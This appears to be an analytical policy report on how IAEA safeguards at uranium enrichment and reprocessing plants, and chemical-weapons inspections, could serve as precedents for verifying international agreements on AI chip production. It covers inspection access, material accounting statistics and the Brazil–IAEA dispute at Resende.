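# Enrichment Plants and Schedule 1 Chemical Facilities as Precedents for Verifying AI Chip Production

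## Why compare AI chip plants with uranium plants and nerve-agent laboratories?

In arms control, verification means checking that states comply with an agreement. Most technologies are stored, moved or used in far too many places for inspectors to visit them all, so negotiators look for a stage of production that takes place at only a few sites. A few-site regime concentrates verification on the small number of sites that make the controlled item. It works from declared sites, which are facilities that a state has reported to the inspecting body.

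Two regimes of this kind already exist. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium under safeguards, its system of accounts, measurements, surveillance and inspections for nuclear material. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects the small facilities where states may lawfully make nerve agents and similar chemicals.

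Advanced AI could become a third case. Governments that agreed to limit its development would need to know who holds the specialised chips that provide the computing power to build it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue for tracking those chips and their supply chain rather than searching for secret data centres. A covert data centre may be hard to find, and even fairly small ones could matter, because advances in distributed training allow many separate data centres to work as one. The chip supply chain, by contrast, is narrow. Inspectors would locate the chips at some starting point and then keep them under watch. They could start from owners' declarations, but owners can leave chips out, which is a reason to count the chips at the plant instead.

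### Enrichment, reprocessing and Schedule 1 production

A nuclear explosive needs material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, most commonly highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium cannot do this because it contains too little uranium-235, the useful isotope. *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*, by Friess, Kütt and colleagues, puts the share at only about 0.7 per cent; nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Almost every enrichment plant now uses gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the slightly heavier molecules of a uranium gas from the lighter ones. Each centrifuge separates them only a little, so plants link many together in long series called cascades.

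Most power reactors burn uranium enriched to 5 per cent or less, while weapon-grade uranium is usually above 90 per cent. The IAEA regards uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more as directly usable in weapons, although Friess and colleagues note that in theory anything above 10 per cent could make a practical weapon.

A plant that enriches uranium to 5 per cent for reactor fuel has already done most of the separation needed to reach 90 per cent for a weapon. A thousand atoms of natural uranium include seven of uranium-235 and 993 unwanted atoms. Ignoring losses, the plant must remove about 860 of the unwanted atoms to reach 5 per cent, and only about 130 more to reach 90 per cent. Its centrifuges can in principle do this remaining work. Mines and fuel factories cannot enrich uranium, which is why inspectors care so much more about enrichment plants.

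Unlike enriched uranium, plutonium forms inside a reactor, when uranium-238 in the fuel is exposed to neutrons. It stays mixed into the spent fuel, which is heavy and intensely radioactive, until reprocessing separates it chemically into a compact product. The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material from which one nuclear weapon could be made, which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Spent fuel from an ordinary light-water reactor is about 1 per cent plutonium, so about 800 kg of it contains one significant quantity. Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, not yet in operation, is designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. At that rate it would separate around 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, or about a thousand significant quantities, though real plants often run far below their design capacity.

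The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into schedules. Schedule 1, the most restricted, covers warfare agents such as sarin and close precursors with few or no peaceful uses. States may still make small amounts for permitted purposes, such as testing protective equipment, but the Convention confines most of that work to a single small-scale facility in each state. Because nerve agents have so few legitimate uses, finding one outside a declared site is close to proof of a violation in itself. Ingredients from earlier in the production chain are weaker evidence, because more of them are ordinary industrial chemicals that thousands of firms buy for legitimate reasons.

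### From wafer to AI accelerator

An AI accelerator is a finished chip package built to train and run AI models. Its main components come from two branches of the chip industry.

The processor starts in a fab, a plant that makes chips on silicon wafers. The fab coats each wafer with a light-sensitive layer, projects a circuit pattern onto it, etches or deposits material along the pattern, and repeats the cycle many times until a grid of identical processors covers the wafer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Memory manufacturers make high-bandwidth memory by stacking memory chips so that data can reach the processor quickly. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one accelerator, which is then tested and assembled into a server.

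These steps are not equally useful to an inspector. Some of the processes that yield AI processors also yield smartphone chips, so a busy fab is weak evidence of AI chip production. The finished products are easier to tell apart. According to the notes to a draft treaty published online with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, current AI chips stand out by their large high-bandwidth memory and their specialised circuits for matrix multiplication, the arithmetic at the core of AI models. The notes acknowledge that these criteria will change as chip designs do. On that description, an accelerator first becomes recognisable at the packaging step, much as uranium becomes weapon material only when a cascade has enriched it past a certain level.

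The resemblance to chemical weapons is weaker. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari point out in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that sarin has no civilian use, while the same cluster of AI chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Finding an undeclared accelerator therefore shows an inspector that someone has it, but not what they use it for. Whether possession matters depends on what the agreement requires of the owner.

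### How many plants there are

According to the notes to the same draft treaty, most AI processors use versions of the five-nanometre process of TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, and probably only two or three plants support that process. TSMC has about 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced processors of this kind. The notes are undated, and their plant count does not cover AI processors made with a newer process or by another manufacturer.

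The notes give two or three dominant companies for high-bandwidth memory, but one company can run several plants. They give no number for advanced packaging. The usual statement that "a few plants" make the world's AI chips therefore rests on an estimated plant count for one of the three steps. That estimate is enough to show that the industry is concentrated, but an inspectorate would need a list of plant addresses.

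The nuclear figures are much firmer. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) lists 23 significant enrichment plants in 14 states for 2025, 19 of them operating, and 18 reprocessing plants in 10 states, 12 of them operating. During 2023, the IAEA had 20 enrichment plants and 11 reprocessing plants under safeguards, about 4 per cent of the 724 nuclear facilities of all types under safeguards. Inspectors also visit the other facilities, so safeguards on these few sensitive plants are part of a much broader system. In 2024, the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

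| Production step | Count | Date and source |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment, worldwide | 23 plants, 19 operating | 2025, SIPRI |
| Uranium enrichment, under safeguards | 20 plants | 2023, IAEA |
| Reprocessing, worldwide | 18 plants, 12 operating | 2025, SIPRI |
| Reprocessing, under safeguards | 11 plants | 2023, IAEA |
| AI processors, TSMC five-nanometre process | Probably 2 or 3 plants | Undated, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies |
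| High-bandwidth memory | 2 or 3 dominant companies; no plant count | Undated, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies |
| Advanced packaging | No count | – |

The table's counts of enrichment plants, 20 from the IAEA and 23 from SIPRI, cover different sets of sites, so they don't show that 20 of 23 plants are under inspection. The IAEA includes laboratories, planned sites and sites being decommissioned, most of which SIPRI leaves out. Only ten of SIPRI's 23 plants appear on the IAEA's list, and they account for a little over a third of the world enrichment capacity that SIPRI records. For reprocessing, the lists share only the two French plants at La Hague, which the IAEA counts as one, and Rokkasho, which has yet to start operating. India has decided not to open any of its reprocessing plants to IAEA inspectors.

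All thirteen enrichment plants missing from the IAEA's list are in states with nuclear weapons: China, India, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. This is because a comprehensive safeguards agreement obliges a state without nuclear weapons to put all its nuclear material under safeguards, whereas the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty choose which plants to offer. Scher and Thiergart consider a hypothetical AI agreement between the United States and China. Only one enrichment plant in those two countries, in China's Shaanxi province, is on the list. The nuclear precedent is strongest for states that have renounced nuclear weapons, but an AI agreement would have to begin with the states furthest ahead in AI.

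### Three different reasons for a short list

Enrichment plants are few because the technology is difficult and supplier states restrict its export. Centrifuges need special materials and very precise engineering, and a state that cannot buy them must learn to build them. Fourteen states have overcome these obstacles, and even a small plant can matter. SIPRI puts the capacity of Pakistan's military plant at Kahuta at 30,000 to 45,000 separative work units a year, the standard measure of enrichment effort. The French commercial plant Georges Besse II has a capacity of 7.5 million, roughly two hundred times as much. Yet Friess and colleagues estimate that Pakistan holds about 5.3 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. A list of the big commercial suppliers would have missed the plants most relevant to proliferation.

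Schedule 1 facilities are few because the Convention forbids more. Many states have the chemists and equipment to make Schedule 1 chemicals, and the count of facilities includes only those that governments have declared.

There are few chip plants because the industry depends on scale and know-how. A leading-edge fab is enormously expensive and pays for itself only at high volume, and much of the skill of running one comes from having run the previous one. No treaty forbids another company from building a rival plant, but law does somewhat reinforce the concentration the market has produced. The United States restricts exports of AI chips, and Scher and Thiergart see export controls as one way to keep computing power in fewer hands.

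How the short list of sites can fail depends on why it is short. If the limit is legal, a state can break it secretly in an ordinary building, without acquiring any machine that foreign suppliers track, and inspectors at the declared laboratory might see nothing unusual for years. An economic limit is harder to break in secret. The notes to the draft treaty describe the chip supply chain as hard to replicate clandestinely, which seems right as long as a competitive plant has to be huge and has to buy its lithography machines from one firm. If those constraints weaken, new plants can appear openly and legally, and the inspectorate's list will be out of date.

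Enrichment gives some idea of how quickly a list of plants can change, even without concealment, when governments want more capacity. Hui Zhang, who follows the Chinese programme through satellite images, reported in 2026 that China was operating three large centrifuge facilities, had commissioned two large plants in 2023 and had begun building two more in late 2024. In January 2026 the US Department of Energy ordered enrichment services from three companies, and SIPRI expects the number of American plants to rise as a result.

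### Diversion, undeclared production and breakout

Diversion is the secret removal of controlled material or items from a declared site, such as a cylinder of enriched uranium leaving an enrichment plant, or a crate of accelerators leaving a packaging plant, with no entry in the books. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants*, a 2019 guide for designers and operators, distinguishes diversion from misuse of the plant, which may mean running undeclared uranium through the cascades to obtain undeclared product, or enriching beyond the declared maximum. An inspector who checked only for missing material could overlook misuse, because it can leave the declared stock intact. The equivalent at a fab would be processing wafers that never entered the production records.

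Undeclared production means making the controlled item at a site the state never reported. North Korea revealed an enrichment plant at Yongbyon in 2010, and according to SIPRI it probably operates at least one more. Even exact measurements at Yongbyon would not account for uranium enriched elsewhere.

Breakout means openly or rapidly switching declared plants to forbidden production before others can respond. A state might enrich uranium to 5 per cent under inspection for years, then expel the inspectors and use the same centrifuges to enrich it towards weapon grade. Everyone would know, so the outcome would depend on whether the plant worked faster than other states reacted. Inspection helps mainly by warning those states early.

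The draft treaty's notes describe a slower version for chips, in which a country joins the agreement, builds a chip supply chain as a member in good standing, and then withdraws. The notes therefore recommend tighter rules on sales of chip-making equipment than on sales of chips. AI chips are typically useful for only a few years, but a plant can keep making them for many.

These forms of cheating call for different defences, and money spent on one may do little against another. This report therefore asks three questions about each regime. The first is how intensely inspectors watch each site. They may visit occasionally or stay for years, as they did at Votkinsk, where, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and checked every truck that came out. The second is how much money and staff inspection requires,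 and what commercial or military secrets a plant's owner puts at risk by letting inspectors in. The third is where cheating moves once the declared sites are under watch.

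## How do inspectors check an enrichment plant without learning its secrets?

Secrecy about centrifuge design kept inspectors out of cascade halls for years. These halls, the most important rooms in an enrichment plant, contain the centrifuges and the pipes that connect them. The few governments and companies that had mastered the technology feared that inspectors would pass knowledge of it to competitors or to states that wanted nuclear weapons. Secrecy and safeguards therefore shared a purpose, since a leaked design could help another state build a plant in secret.

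But inspectors who stayed outside the halls could establish very little. In *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, an interview transcript from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a former IAEA official recalls that inspectors asked to enter the plant at Almelo, in the Netherlands, and were told they could work only outside. The official says that from there they could give no assurance that the plant had not diverted uranium or enriched it further than declared.

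### The Hexapartite bargain

*The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker 2017) traces more than a decade of delay to disagreements of this kind among states and inspectorates. The project that ended the delay ran from November 1980 to March 1983 and was named for six states with centrifuge technology: the United States, Japan, Australia, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. The IAEA and Euratom, the European Community's nuclear inspectorate, also took part. Even Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, which ran a joint enrichment programme, struggled to agree. Government papers that Walker examined show that by late 1981 Britain and West Germany feared the Dutch would settle inspection terms for Almelo alone, against their partners' positions.

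In *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, an American contribution to the negotiations, Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981) considered a plant then planned at Portsmouth, Ohio. They listed 290 combinations of instrument, location, purpose and working method, judged 84 feasible, and merged these into ten candidate strategies. Some would have put radiation detectors on the roof or behind ports in the outer wall, so that inspectors rarely had to enter. Others would have sent inspectors onto the cascade floor with portable instruments every week or month. The negotiators faced a trade-off, because the floor offered most of the useful information but also exposed the most technology.

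The American team also considered having plant employees carry the inspectors' cameras through the building. This would have protected the technology very well, but the party under inspection would have controlled the evidence. The team rejected the idea as impracticable because an inspector could not be sure where the camera was or what it was pointing at.

The project settled on limited-frequency unannounced access. Menzel, in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*, a report based on the project's text, calls it the best solution for commercial centrifuge plants in states that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors from the IAEA or Euratom may ask to enter a cascade hall during a scheduled inspection or unannounced, and the operator must let them in within two hours. Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006), in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and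 Short-Notice Random Inspections*, give an expected frequency of 4 to 12 visits a year, on top of 12 to 15 routine visits to the rest of the plant.

Those figures applied to plants with a capacity of up to about 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year. The amount of separative work depends on how much uranium a plant processes, how enriched the uranium is at the start and how far the plant enriches it. One tonne equals 1,000 separative work units, so Georges Besse II is a 7,500-tonne plant, far larger than the plants those figures covered.

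Limiting visits restricts what inspectors can learn about the technology, and giving no warning makes it hard for an operator to prepare. In two hours, an operator could cover an instrument display but probably could not restore altered pipework. The rules vary in practice. Durst, McGinnis and colleagues (2009), in *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities*, report 4 to 14 visits a year and say that some countries do not admit inspectors at night, at weekends or on holidays.

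Once inside, inspectors look for equipment that could feed or withdraw uranium at undeclared points in the cascades, and for changes in how the cascades connect. They compare the pipes with an album of reference photographs. The photographs reveal sensitive details, so the album normally stays at the plant in an enclosure sealed by both the IAEA and the national authorities. Inspectors may also wipe surfaces for traces of uranium and measure the radiation from pipes. According to Durst and colleagues, inspectors do not need to see the rotors, bearings or other internal parts of a centrifuge, which the casing normally hides.

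The compromise works because much of the secret technology is inside the casings, while a switch to weapon-grade production would show in the pipework between cascades and in the gas flowing through it. Plant designers can separate the two further. The IAEA's 2019 design guide suggests fixed inspection routes from which inspectors can see the piping but not proprietary equipment. It accepts curtains or covers only where keeping inspectors away from a location would not protect the information adequately.

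### What inspectors must rule out

Access to the halls is only one part of the system. Uranium enters a centrifuge plant in large steel cylinders as uranium hexafluoride, a compound that turns to gas when heated. It leaves in other cylinders, either as enriched product or as "tails", the depleted remainder. Inspectors have a separate detection goal and a separate set of tools for diversion and for each form of misuse.

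| What inspectors must rule out | Amount to detect, and how soon | Main tools |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of declared material | 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, within a year | Material balance, weighing and sampling of cylinders, seals |
| Unreported extra production | The same 75 kg, within a year | Random inspections, daily declarations, cameras where cylinders connect to the plant |
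| Enrichment above the declared level | 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, within a month | Unannounced access, design checks, pipe measurements, swipe samples |

The basic tool for detecting the removal of declared material is the material balance. The operator takes the stock at the start of the year, adds receipts, and subtracts shipments and the stock at the end. The result would be zero if measurements were perfect and nothing was lost. In practice there is a remainder, called the material unaccounted for, and inspectors have to judge whether measurement error can explain it.

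Inspectors check the operator's figures by choosing cylinders at random, weighing them, and measuring the gamma rays that uranium-235 emits to estimate the enrichment. They also take samples from a smaller number of cylinders for laboratory analysis, which is slower but far more accurate. The aim in the IAEA's guide is to have all receipts and shipments available for checking and to verify at least 20 per cent of the flow. Seals show whether anyone has opened a cylinder since inspectors checked it. Durst and colleagues describe interim inspections every month, or three to six times a year at random, and an annual stocktaking that can take ten inspectors five working days.

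At a very large plant, this arithmetic can miss a loss even if everyone measures well. *Defining the Needs for Non Destructive Assay of UF6* (Boyer, Swinhoe and colleagues, 2009) considers a plant with a capacity of 3,000 tonnes of separative work a year, where the operator's measurements have a standard error of only 0.2 per cent. Over a year, that error amounts to about 0.7 of a significant quantity of product, where one significant quantity is 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium. To avoid frequent false alarms, the IAEA sets its alarm at three times the standard error, or about 1.9 significant quantities here. A loss of that size would have an even chance of triggering the alarm, and a loss of one significant quantity would probably not trigger it, so inspectors also need the cylinder checks and seals.

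Unreported extra production was the main gap in the Hexapartite approach. A plant's material accounts can still balance, and because the extra product has an ordinary level of enrichment, an instrument that detects weapon-grade uranium will not register it. When Boyer, Gordon and Jo wrote in 2006, inspectors visited centrifuge plants up to 17 to 21 times a year but had no way to detect such production.

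Their remedy was a "mailbox", a tamper-resistant computer in which the operator records each day which cylinders have arrived, which are connected to the plant and what they weigh. The operator cannot change the entries later. Inspectors arrive at random times and compare the entries with what they find. Cameras where the cylinders connect would show any attempt to remove one after an inspection is announced but before the inspectors arrive. The operator must also keep cylinders on site for an agreed holding period, so that inspectors have enough to choose from. This period can be shorter if inspectors visit more often. For a 1,000-tonne plant, Boyer and colleagues paired six random inspections a year with a holding period of 32 days, and 14 inspections a year with one of 14 days.

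They also calculated how many visits it would take to catch extra production. If undeclared cylinders are present on *T* days out of *T₀*, and inspectors make *r* random visits, the probability of detection is

P = 1 − (1 − T/T₀)ʳ

In one example, the operator of a 1,000-tonne plant has understated its capacity by 20 per cent and uses the hidden part for undeclared production. Making low-enriched product containing 75 kg of uranium-235 takes 19 days, and the operator might risk it on any of 351 days. With 13 visits a year, inspectors have a just over even chance of detecting it. A plant four times as large, hiding the same share of its capacity, would need only about five days, so by the same formula inspectors would need about 50 visits a year for the same chance.

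The IAEA included the idea in a new model approach. A trial at the Urenco plant in Gronau, Germany, demonstrated it successfully, according to the 2009 paper by Boyer and colleagues. According to the IAEA's 2019 guide, mailboxes and short-notice random inspections are among the measures now available, and combining them can require fewer inspection days than scheduled visits.

Enrichment above the declared level is the most urgent concern, because the product may be directly usable in a weapon. To detect it, inspectors rely heavily on the unannounced visits to the cascade halls. These visits build on checks of the plant's design, which inspectors repeat throughout the plant's life. The checks begin before or during construction, when inspectors can compare drawings with pipes that walls or floors may later cover.

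Radiation detectors on the outside of the pipes can reveal highly enriched uranium inside. Since 1996 inspectors have also used environmental sampling, in which they wipe surfaces with a cloth and a laboratory analyses the uranium in the dust. A trace of highly enriched uranium in a plant that has declared enrichment only up to 5 per cent needs an explanation, although contamination from earlier work at the site or from a careless inspector can also leave such traces. Sampling can detect past activity as well as what is in the pipes on the day of the visit. But laboratory analysis takes time, and an operator who no longer cares about concealment may need very little time to produce highly enriched uranium.

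### A large plant can outrun occasional visits

*Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Goldston, Walker and Glaser, 2016) estimates how quickly a large commercial plant could make weapon-grade uranium if its operator attempted breakout. The paper's reference plant has eight units, each with a capacity of 500 tonnes of separative work a year. Their combined capacity of 4,000 tonnes a year is roughly half that of Georges Besse II and enough to fuel about 30 large reactors.

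Under ideal conditions, producing one significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium takes about 5 tonnes of separative work from natural uranium, but only 1.2 tonnes from uranium already enriched to 5 per cent. A plant with a capacity of 4,000 tonnes of separative work a year could therefore produce at most about nine significant quantities a day until its stock of 5 per cent uranium ran out.

No real plant could do this, because cascades built for reactor fuel are inefficient at higher enrichment. In the study's more realistic case, the operator converts only one 500-tonne unit, and the other seven keep making 5 per cent uranium to supply it. The plant could then make 12 significant quantities a month as long as natural uranium kept arriving. If the operator also had ten days' production from those seven units in store, the plant could make 17 in one month. That would use up the stored uranium,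 so output should then fall back towards 12.

These numbers do not include the time to convert the unit and bring it to a steady state, which Goldston and colleagues say might take only days. They also use round figures for the centrifuges and assume that the operator accepts a good deal of waste to save time, and they say that such scenarios give only a qualitative sense of the problem. Even if the true rate were a quarter of their estimate, the plant would produce about four significant quantities in a month, the period within which the IAEA aims to detect one.

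Suppose inspectors making Hexapartite visits enter the cascade halls 12 times a year on random days. The chance that at least one visit falls within any given ten-day period is less than 30 per cent. A plant producing 17 significant quantities a month could make enough material for more than five weapons in that time. Routine inspections elsewhere in the plant improve the odds, but mainly if inspectors use them to request access to the halls. Visits several weeks apart may have been adequate for the plants of the early 1980s, but they are probably too infrequent for a large modern plant unless it is monitored between visits.

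Goldston and colleagues therefore propose a set of unattended instruments, some already in development or use, from which the IAEA could choose according to the plant and the state. The On-Line Enrichment Monitor attaches to the outside of a pipe and counts gamma rays to measure how much uranium-235 the gas contains. Pressure and temperature readings show the total amount of gas, and the two results together give the enrichment. The reference plant would need 24 monitors, three for each unit. The IAEA was starting to install these monitors at enrichment plants when the study appeared, and one of their first uses was in Iran in January 2016.

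Other instruments would weigh cylinders continuously while they fill or empty, and measure the uranium in cylinders entering and leaving the plant. Together with the enrichment monitors, they would allow a material balance for each unit in nearly real time. One weakness is that the operator shares control of the scales, so Goldston and colleagues would add flow meters under IAEA seal to give inspectors an independent measurement of the gas passing through each unit.

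If the flow stops, the reason may be ordinary maintenance. Sending inspectors every time would be expensive for everyone, so the study suggests ways to detect rebuilding work remotely. Uranium hexafluoride reacts with moisture in the air to form hydrogen fluoride, so lasers could reveal an opened pipe by detecting that gas. Electronic seals could report when someone uses an important connection point. Cameras with software could compare the pipes with their approved layout and report any change without sending pictures. More speculatively, robots with neutron detectors could patrol for cylinders of highly enriched uranium.

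These proposals protect secrets by limiting the data that leaves the building. Each instrument might send just two bits every six hours, showing whether it was working and whether it had detected anything a person needed to check. An outsider who intercepted the message would learn almost nothing about the centrifuges. Operators might also benefit, because they could ship product cylinders without waiting for an inspector to come and approve them.

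False alarms would have to be extremely rare. The 24 enrichment monitors alone, reporting every six hours, would send about 35,000 messages a year. Limiting them to one false alarm a year would allow no more than one wrong message in 35,000. The study also recommends that the IAEA normally wait for several independent signals of a problem before demanding entry at two hours' notice.

If the plant then refused, or inspectors found serious misuse, the IAEA's Director General could convene its Board of Governors within hours. Instruments can cut the delay before an alarm from weeks to hours, but they cannot make governments respond faster. The IAEA has accepted at least part of the concern about speed, acknowledging in its 2019 guide that some plants could produce a significant quantity in less time than experts had thought, and that the Hexapartite approach has weaknesses.

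### Brazil's screens at Resende

The Hexapartite terms left room for argument about what inspectors could see in a particular hall. Such an argument arose in 2004 at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, where Brazil was building an enrichment plant for reactor fuel. According to the magazine Arms Control Today, inspectors who arrived that April could not view many of the centrifuge components, but Brazil let them work around the plant and monitor uranium as it arrived and left. Brazilian officials argued that no rule obliged the country to disclose every detail of the process. The magazine also reported their claim that the machines were up to 30 per cent more efficient than earlier ones, and that competitors could steal the design if inspectors saw it.

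Brazil at first offered something close to the perimeter checks at Almelo, but the IAEA wanted more. The agency was already inspecting ten other centrifuge facilities, the Carnegie Endowment (2004) noted, so Brazil was asking for unusual treatment. Brazil's secrecy also added to suspicion. Arms Control Today's *Brazil as Litmus Test* describes persistent rumours that Brazil was hiding technology it had obtained covertly, perhaps a Urenco design from Germany or a design from Pakistan. The minister responsible, Eduardo Campos, insisted that the technology was entirely Brazilian and, as Agência Brasil reported, called any doubt about the project's peaceful purpose unacceptable.

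*Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* (2004), an article in *Science*, estimated that the plant could enrich enough uranium for several nuclear weapons a year if Brazil configured it for that purpose. It warned that the outcome would set a precedent for Iran and for any other treaty member that built an enrichment plant. If Brazil could keep inspectors away from the cascades, a government with worse intentions could ask for the same terms.

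Brazil and the IAEA settled their dispute by changing what inspectors could see. On 19 October 2004, Brazil showed inspectors the pipes and valves but kept the other centrifuge components behind panels. An IAEA team returned for three days in November. The Los Angeles Times' *Brazil, IAEA Reportedly Reach Pact* reported that Campos said afterwards that the agency had verified the plant's design, while an IAEA spokeswoman said that the agency was still assessing the inspection approach. The two sides reached an agreement within days. MercoPress' *IAEA and Brazil agree on atomic inspection* (2004) reported that the plant would enrich only small amounts of uranium for the first six to eight months. Arms Control Today's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005) treated the IAEA's acceptance of the deal as the end of the dispute. Brazil inaugurated the plant in May 2006.

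Brazil kept its centrifuges behind screens, but the IAEA could see the parts that matter most for detecting a change in the cascades. This was much better than perimeter checks but less than the IAEA had asked for. The precedent was therefore mixed, because a state could resist for months and keep its screens, though it could not exclude inspectors from the piping.

### What secrecy costs in assurance

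How much inspectors lose by not seeing the centrifuges depends on which kind of cheating they are looking for. They lose fairly little when looking for weapon-grade enrichment, because the evidence reaches places they can examine without looking inside a centrifuge. The panels that hide the centrifuges at Resende, for example, don't stop inspectors from tracing a pipe. If inspectors can also measure the enrichment of the gas or take swipe samples, they have little need to know how the rotor works.

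Unreported production of low-enriched uranium is harder to rule out. At some plants, the IAEA compares the declared quantities of uranium with the amount of separative work the plant can do. An operator who has understated that capacity can make extra product without appearing to exceed it. Owners want to keep the performance of each centrifuge secret, which makes the stated capacity hard to check. Brazil claimed an efficiency advantage of up to 30 per cent, which is larger than the 20 per cent of hidden capacity in the calculation by Boyer, Gordon and Jo. Nothing suggests that Brazil understated its capacity, but the comparison shows that uncertainty about the machines can be as large as the hidden capacity inspectors are trying to detect. In that case, inspectors have to rely more heavily on counting and weighing every cylinder that connects to the plant.

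Secrecy also makes it harder to know what happens between visits. Durst and colleagues report that operators or national authorities generally do not allow IAEA cameras in cascade halls and seldom let inspectors take gas samples there, although the IAEA's criteria provide for sampling. Swipe samples can replace some of the missing evidence about highly enriched uranium, but not a continuous record of who worked on the pipes and when. Cameras that report changes without sending images would therefore be valuable.

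States that have accepted the Additional Protocol give inspectors wider rights, including access to any place on a nuclear site at two hours' notice if the inspectors are already there for another inspection. The state may use managed access to hide commercial or proliferation-sensitive information during the visit. It must say in advance what it intends to restrict and why, and the restrictions may not prevent inspectors from obtaining credible assurance that nothing undeclared is present. If inspectors cannot take a sample where they choose, the state must make every reasonable effort to offer another way to answer their question.

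The rule makes the state responsible for finding a substitute for whatever it conceals, but someone still has to judge whether the substitute is good enough. Durst and colleagues note that excessive concealment may leave the IAEA unable to meet its objectives, in which case the matter can go to the national authorities and the Board of Governors. Usually the inspectors return once the parties have clarified the terms. At a plant that could produce several weapons' worth of uranium within days, this delay may matter more than anything the state hides behind screens.

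## Why can a large reprocessing plant never be fully accounted for?

At an enrichment plant, uranium arrives and leaves in steel cylinders that inspectors can count, weigh and seal. A reprocessing plant also starts with countable objects, the spent fuel assemblies from a reactor, but its first step is to chop them up and dissolve them in nitric acid. The dissolved fuel, about 1 per cent plutonium and 96 per cent uranium, then flows as an intensely radioactive liquid through tanks, pipes, extraction columns and evaporators behind heavy shielding.

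Inspectors have to calculate how much plutonium the liquid contains by measuring its volume in a tank and analysing a small sample to find the concentration. The first accurate measurement takes place in the input accountability tank, which collects the dissolved fuel. Until then, the only figure is the reactor operator's estimate of how much plutonium formed in the fuel.

Some plutonium never reaches a tank where anyone can measure it well. It stays in the chopped metal cladding, in undissolved particles, in liquid waste, or stuck to the equipment. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) reports that at a small German plant in Karlsruhe, the IAEA learned that the operator was filtering samples before analysis, so the laboratory never measured the plutonium in the undissolved particles.

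### How measurement errors add up

The material balance works here as it does at an enrichment plant. Over any chosen period,

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

where shipments include waste as well as product. Each of the four terms has an error, and subtracting one term from another does not remove it. If the errors are independent, their squares add:

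σ = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + σ₄²)

Here σ₁ to σ₄ are the standard errors of the four terms, and σ is the standard error of the result. Suppose a plant receives 8,000 kg of plutonium in a year, ships out nearly as much, and measures each total with a standard error of 0.7 per cent, or 56 kg. Even if the stocktaking were perfect and no plutonium were missing, the standard error of the material unaccounted for would still be about 79 kg.

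Taking more measurements reduces only random errors, which vary from batch to batch and largely cancel. A slightly miscalibrated tank causes a systematic error, which shifts every result in the same direction. *Volume Measurement System for Plutonium Nitrate Solution and its Uncertainty* (Hosoma, 2010) reports fifteen years of very good volume measurements at a Japanese plutonium conversion plant, with a random error of 0.15 per cent and a systematic error below 0.1 per cent. If a plant measured 8,000 kg in 400 equal batches over a year, that random error would come to only 0.6 kg. A systematic error of 0.1 per cent would come to 8 kg, which is one significant quantity, and the concentration measurements would add more error.

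Real plants do worse. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) reports that the IAEA expected an error of 1 per cent when a reprocessing plant closed its material balance, both in 1990 and in 2001. Rokkasho would handle 8,000 kg of plutonium in a full year, so a 1 per cent error would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) takes this calculation from Shirley Johnson, who once headed the IAEA's Rokkasho safeguards project. The error at the 3,000-tonne enrichment plant in the previous section was 0.7 of a significant quantity, and that uranium would have needed further enrichment before use in a weapon.

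The loss that inspectors can reliably detect is larger still, because they also have to avoid false alarms. In the 1970s the IAEA's advisers recommended a detection probability of 90 to 95 per cent, with false alarms in no more than 5 per cent of cases. With a standard error of 80 kg, an alarm set at 1.645 standard errors, or 132 kg, would go off wrongly in 5 per cent of honest years. For it to go off in 95 per cent of the years when plutonium really is missing, the loss must be another 1.645 standard errors above the alarm level:

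3.29 × 0.01 × 8,000 kg ≈ 263 kg

That is enough for about 33 weapons. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made the same calculation in 1990 with a slightly lower throughput and got 246 kg. By the same formula, a loss of 8 kg would set off the alarm in about 6 per cent of years, hardly more often than if nothing were lost. To detect 8 kg reliably from annual accounts alone, the plant would have to cut its error from 1 per cent to about 0.03 per cent.

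### What shorter balance periods fix

Less plutonium passes through the plant in a month than in a year, so a 1 per cent error is a smaller weight. The same formula gives these figures for a plant that runs all year:

| Balance period | Plutonium processed | 1% error | Smallest sudden loss reliably detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 263 kg |
| One month | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 22 kg |
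| Ten days | 219 kg | 2.2 kg | 7 kg |
| One week | 153 kg | 1.5 kg | 5 kg |

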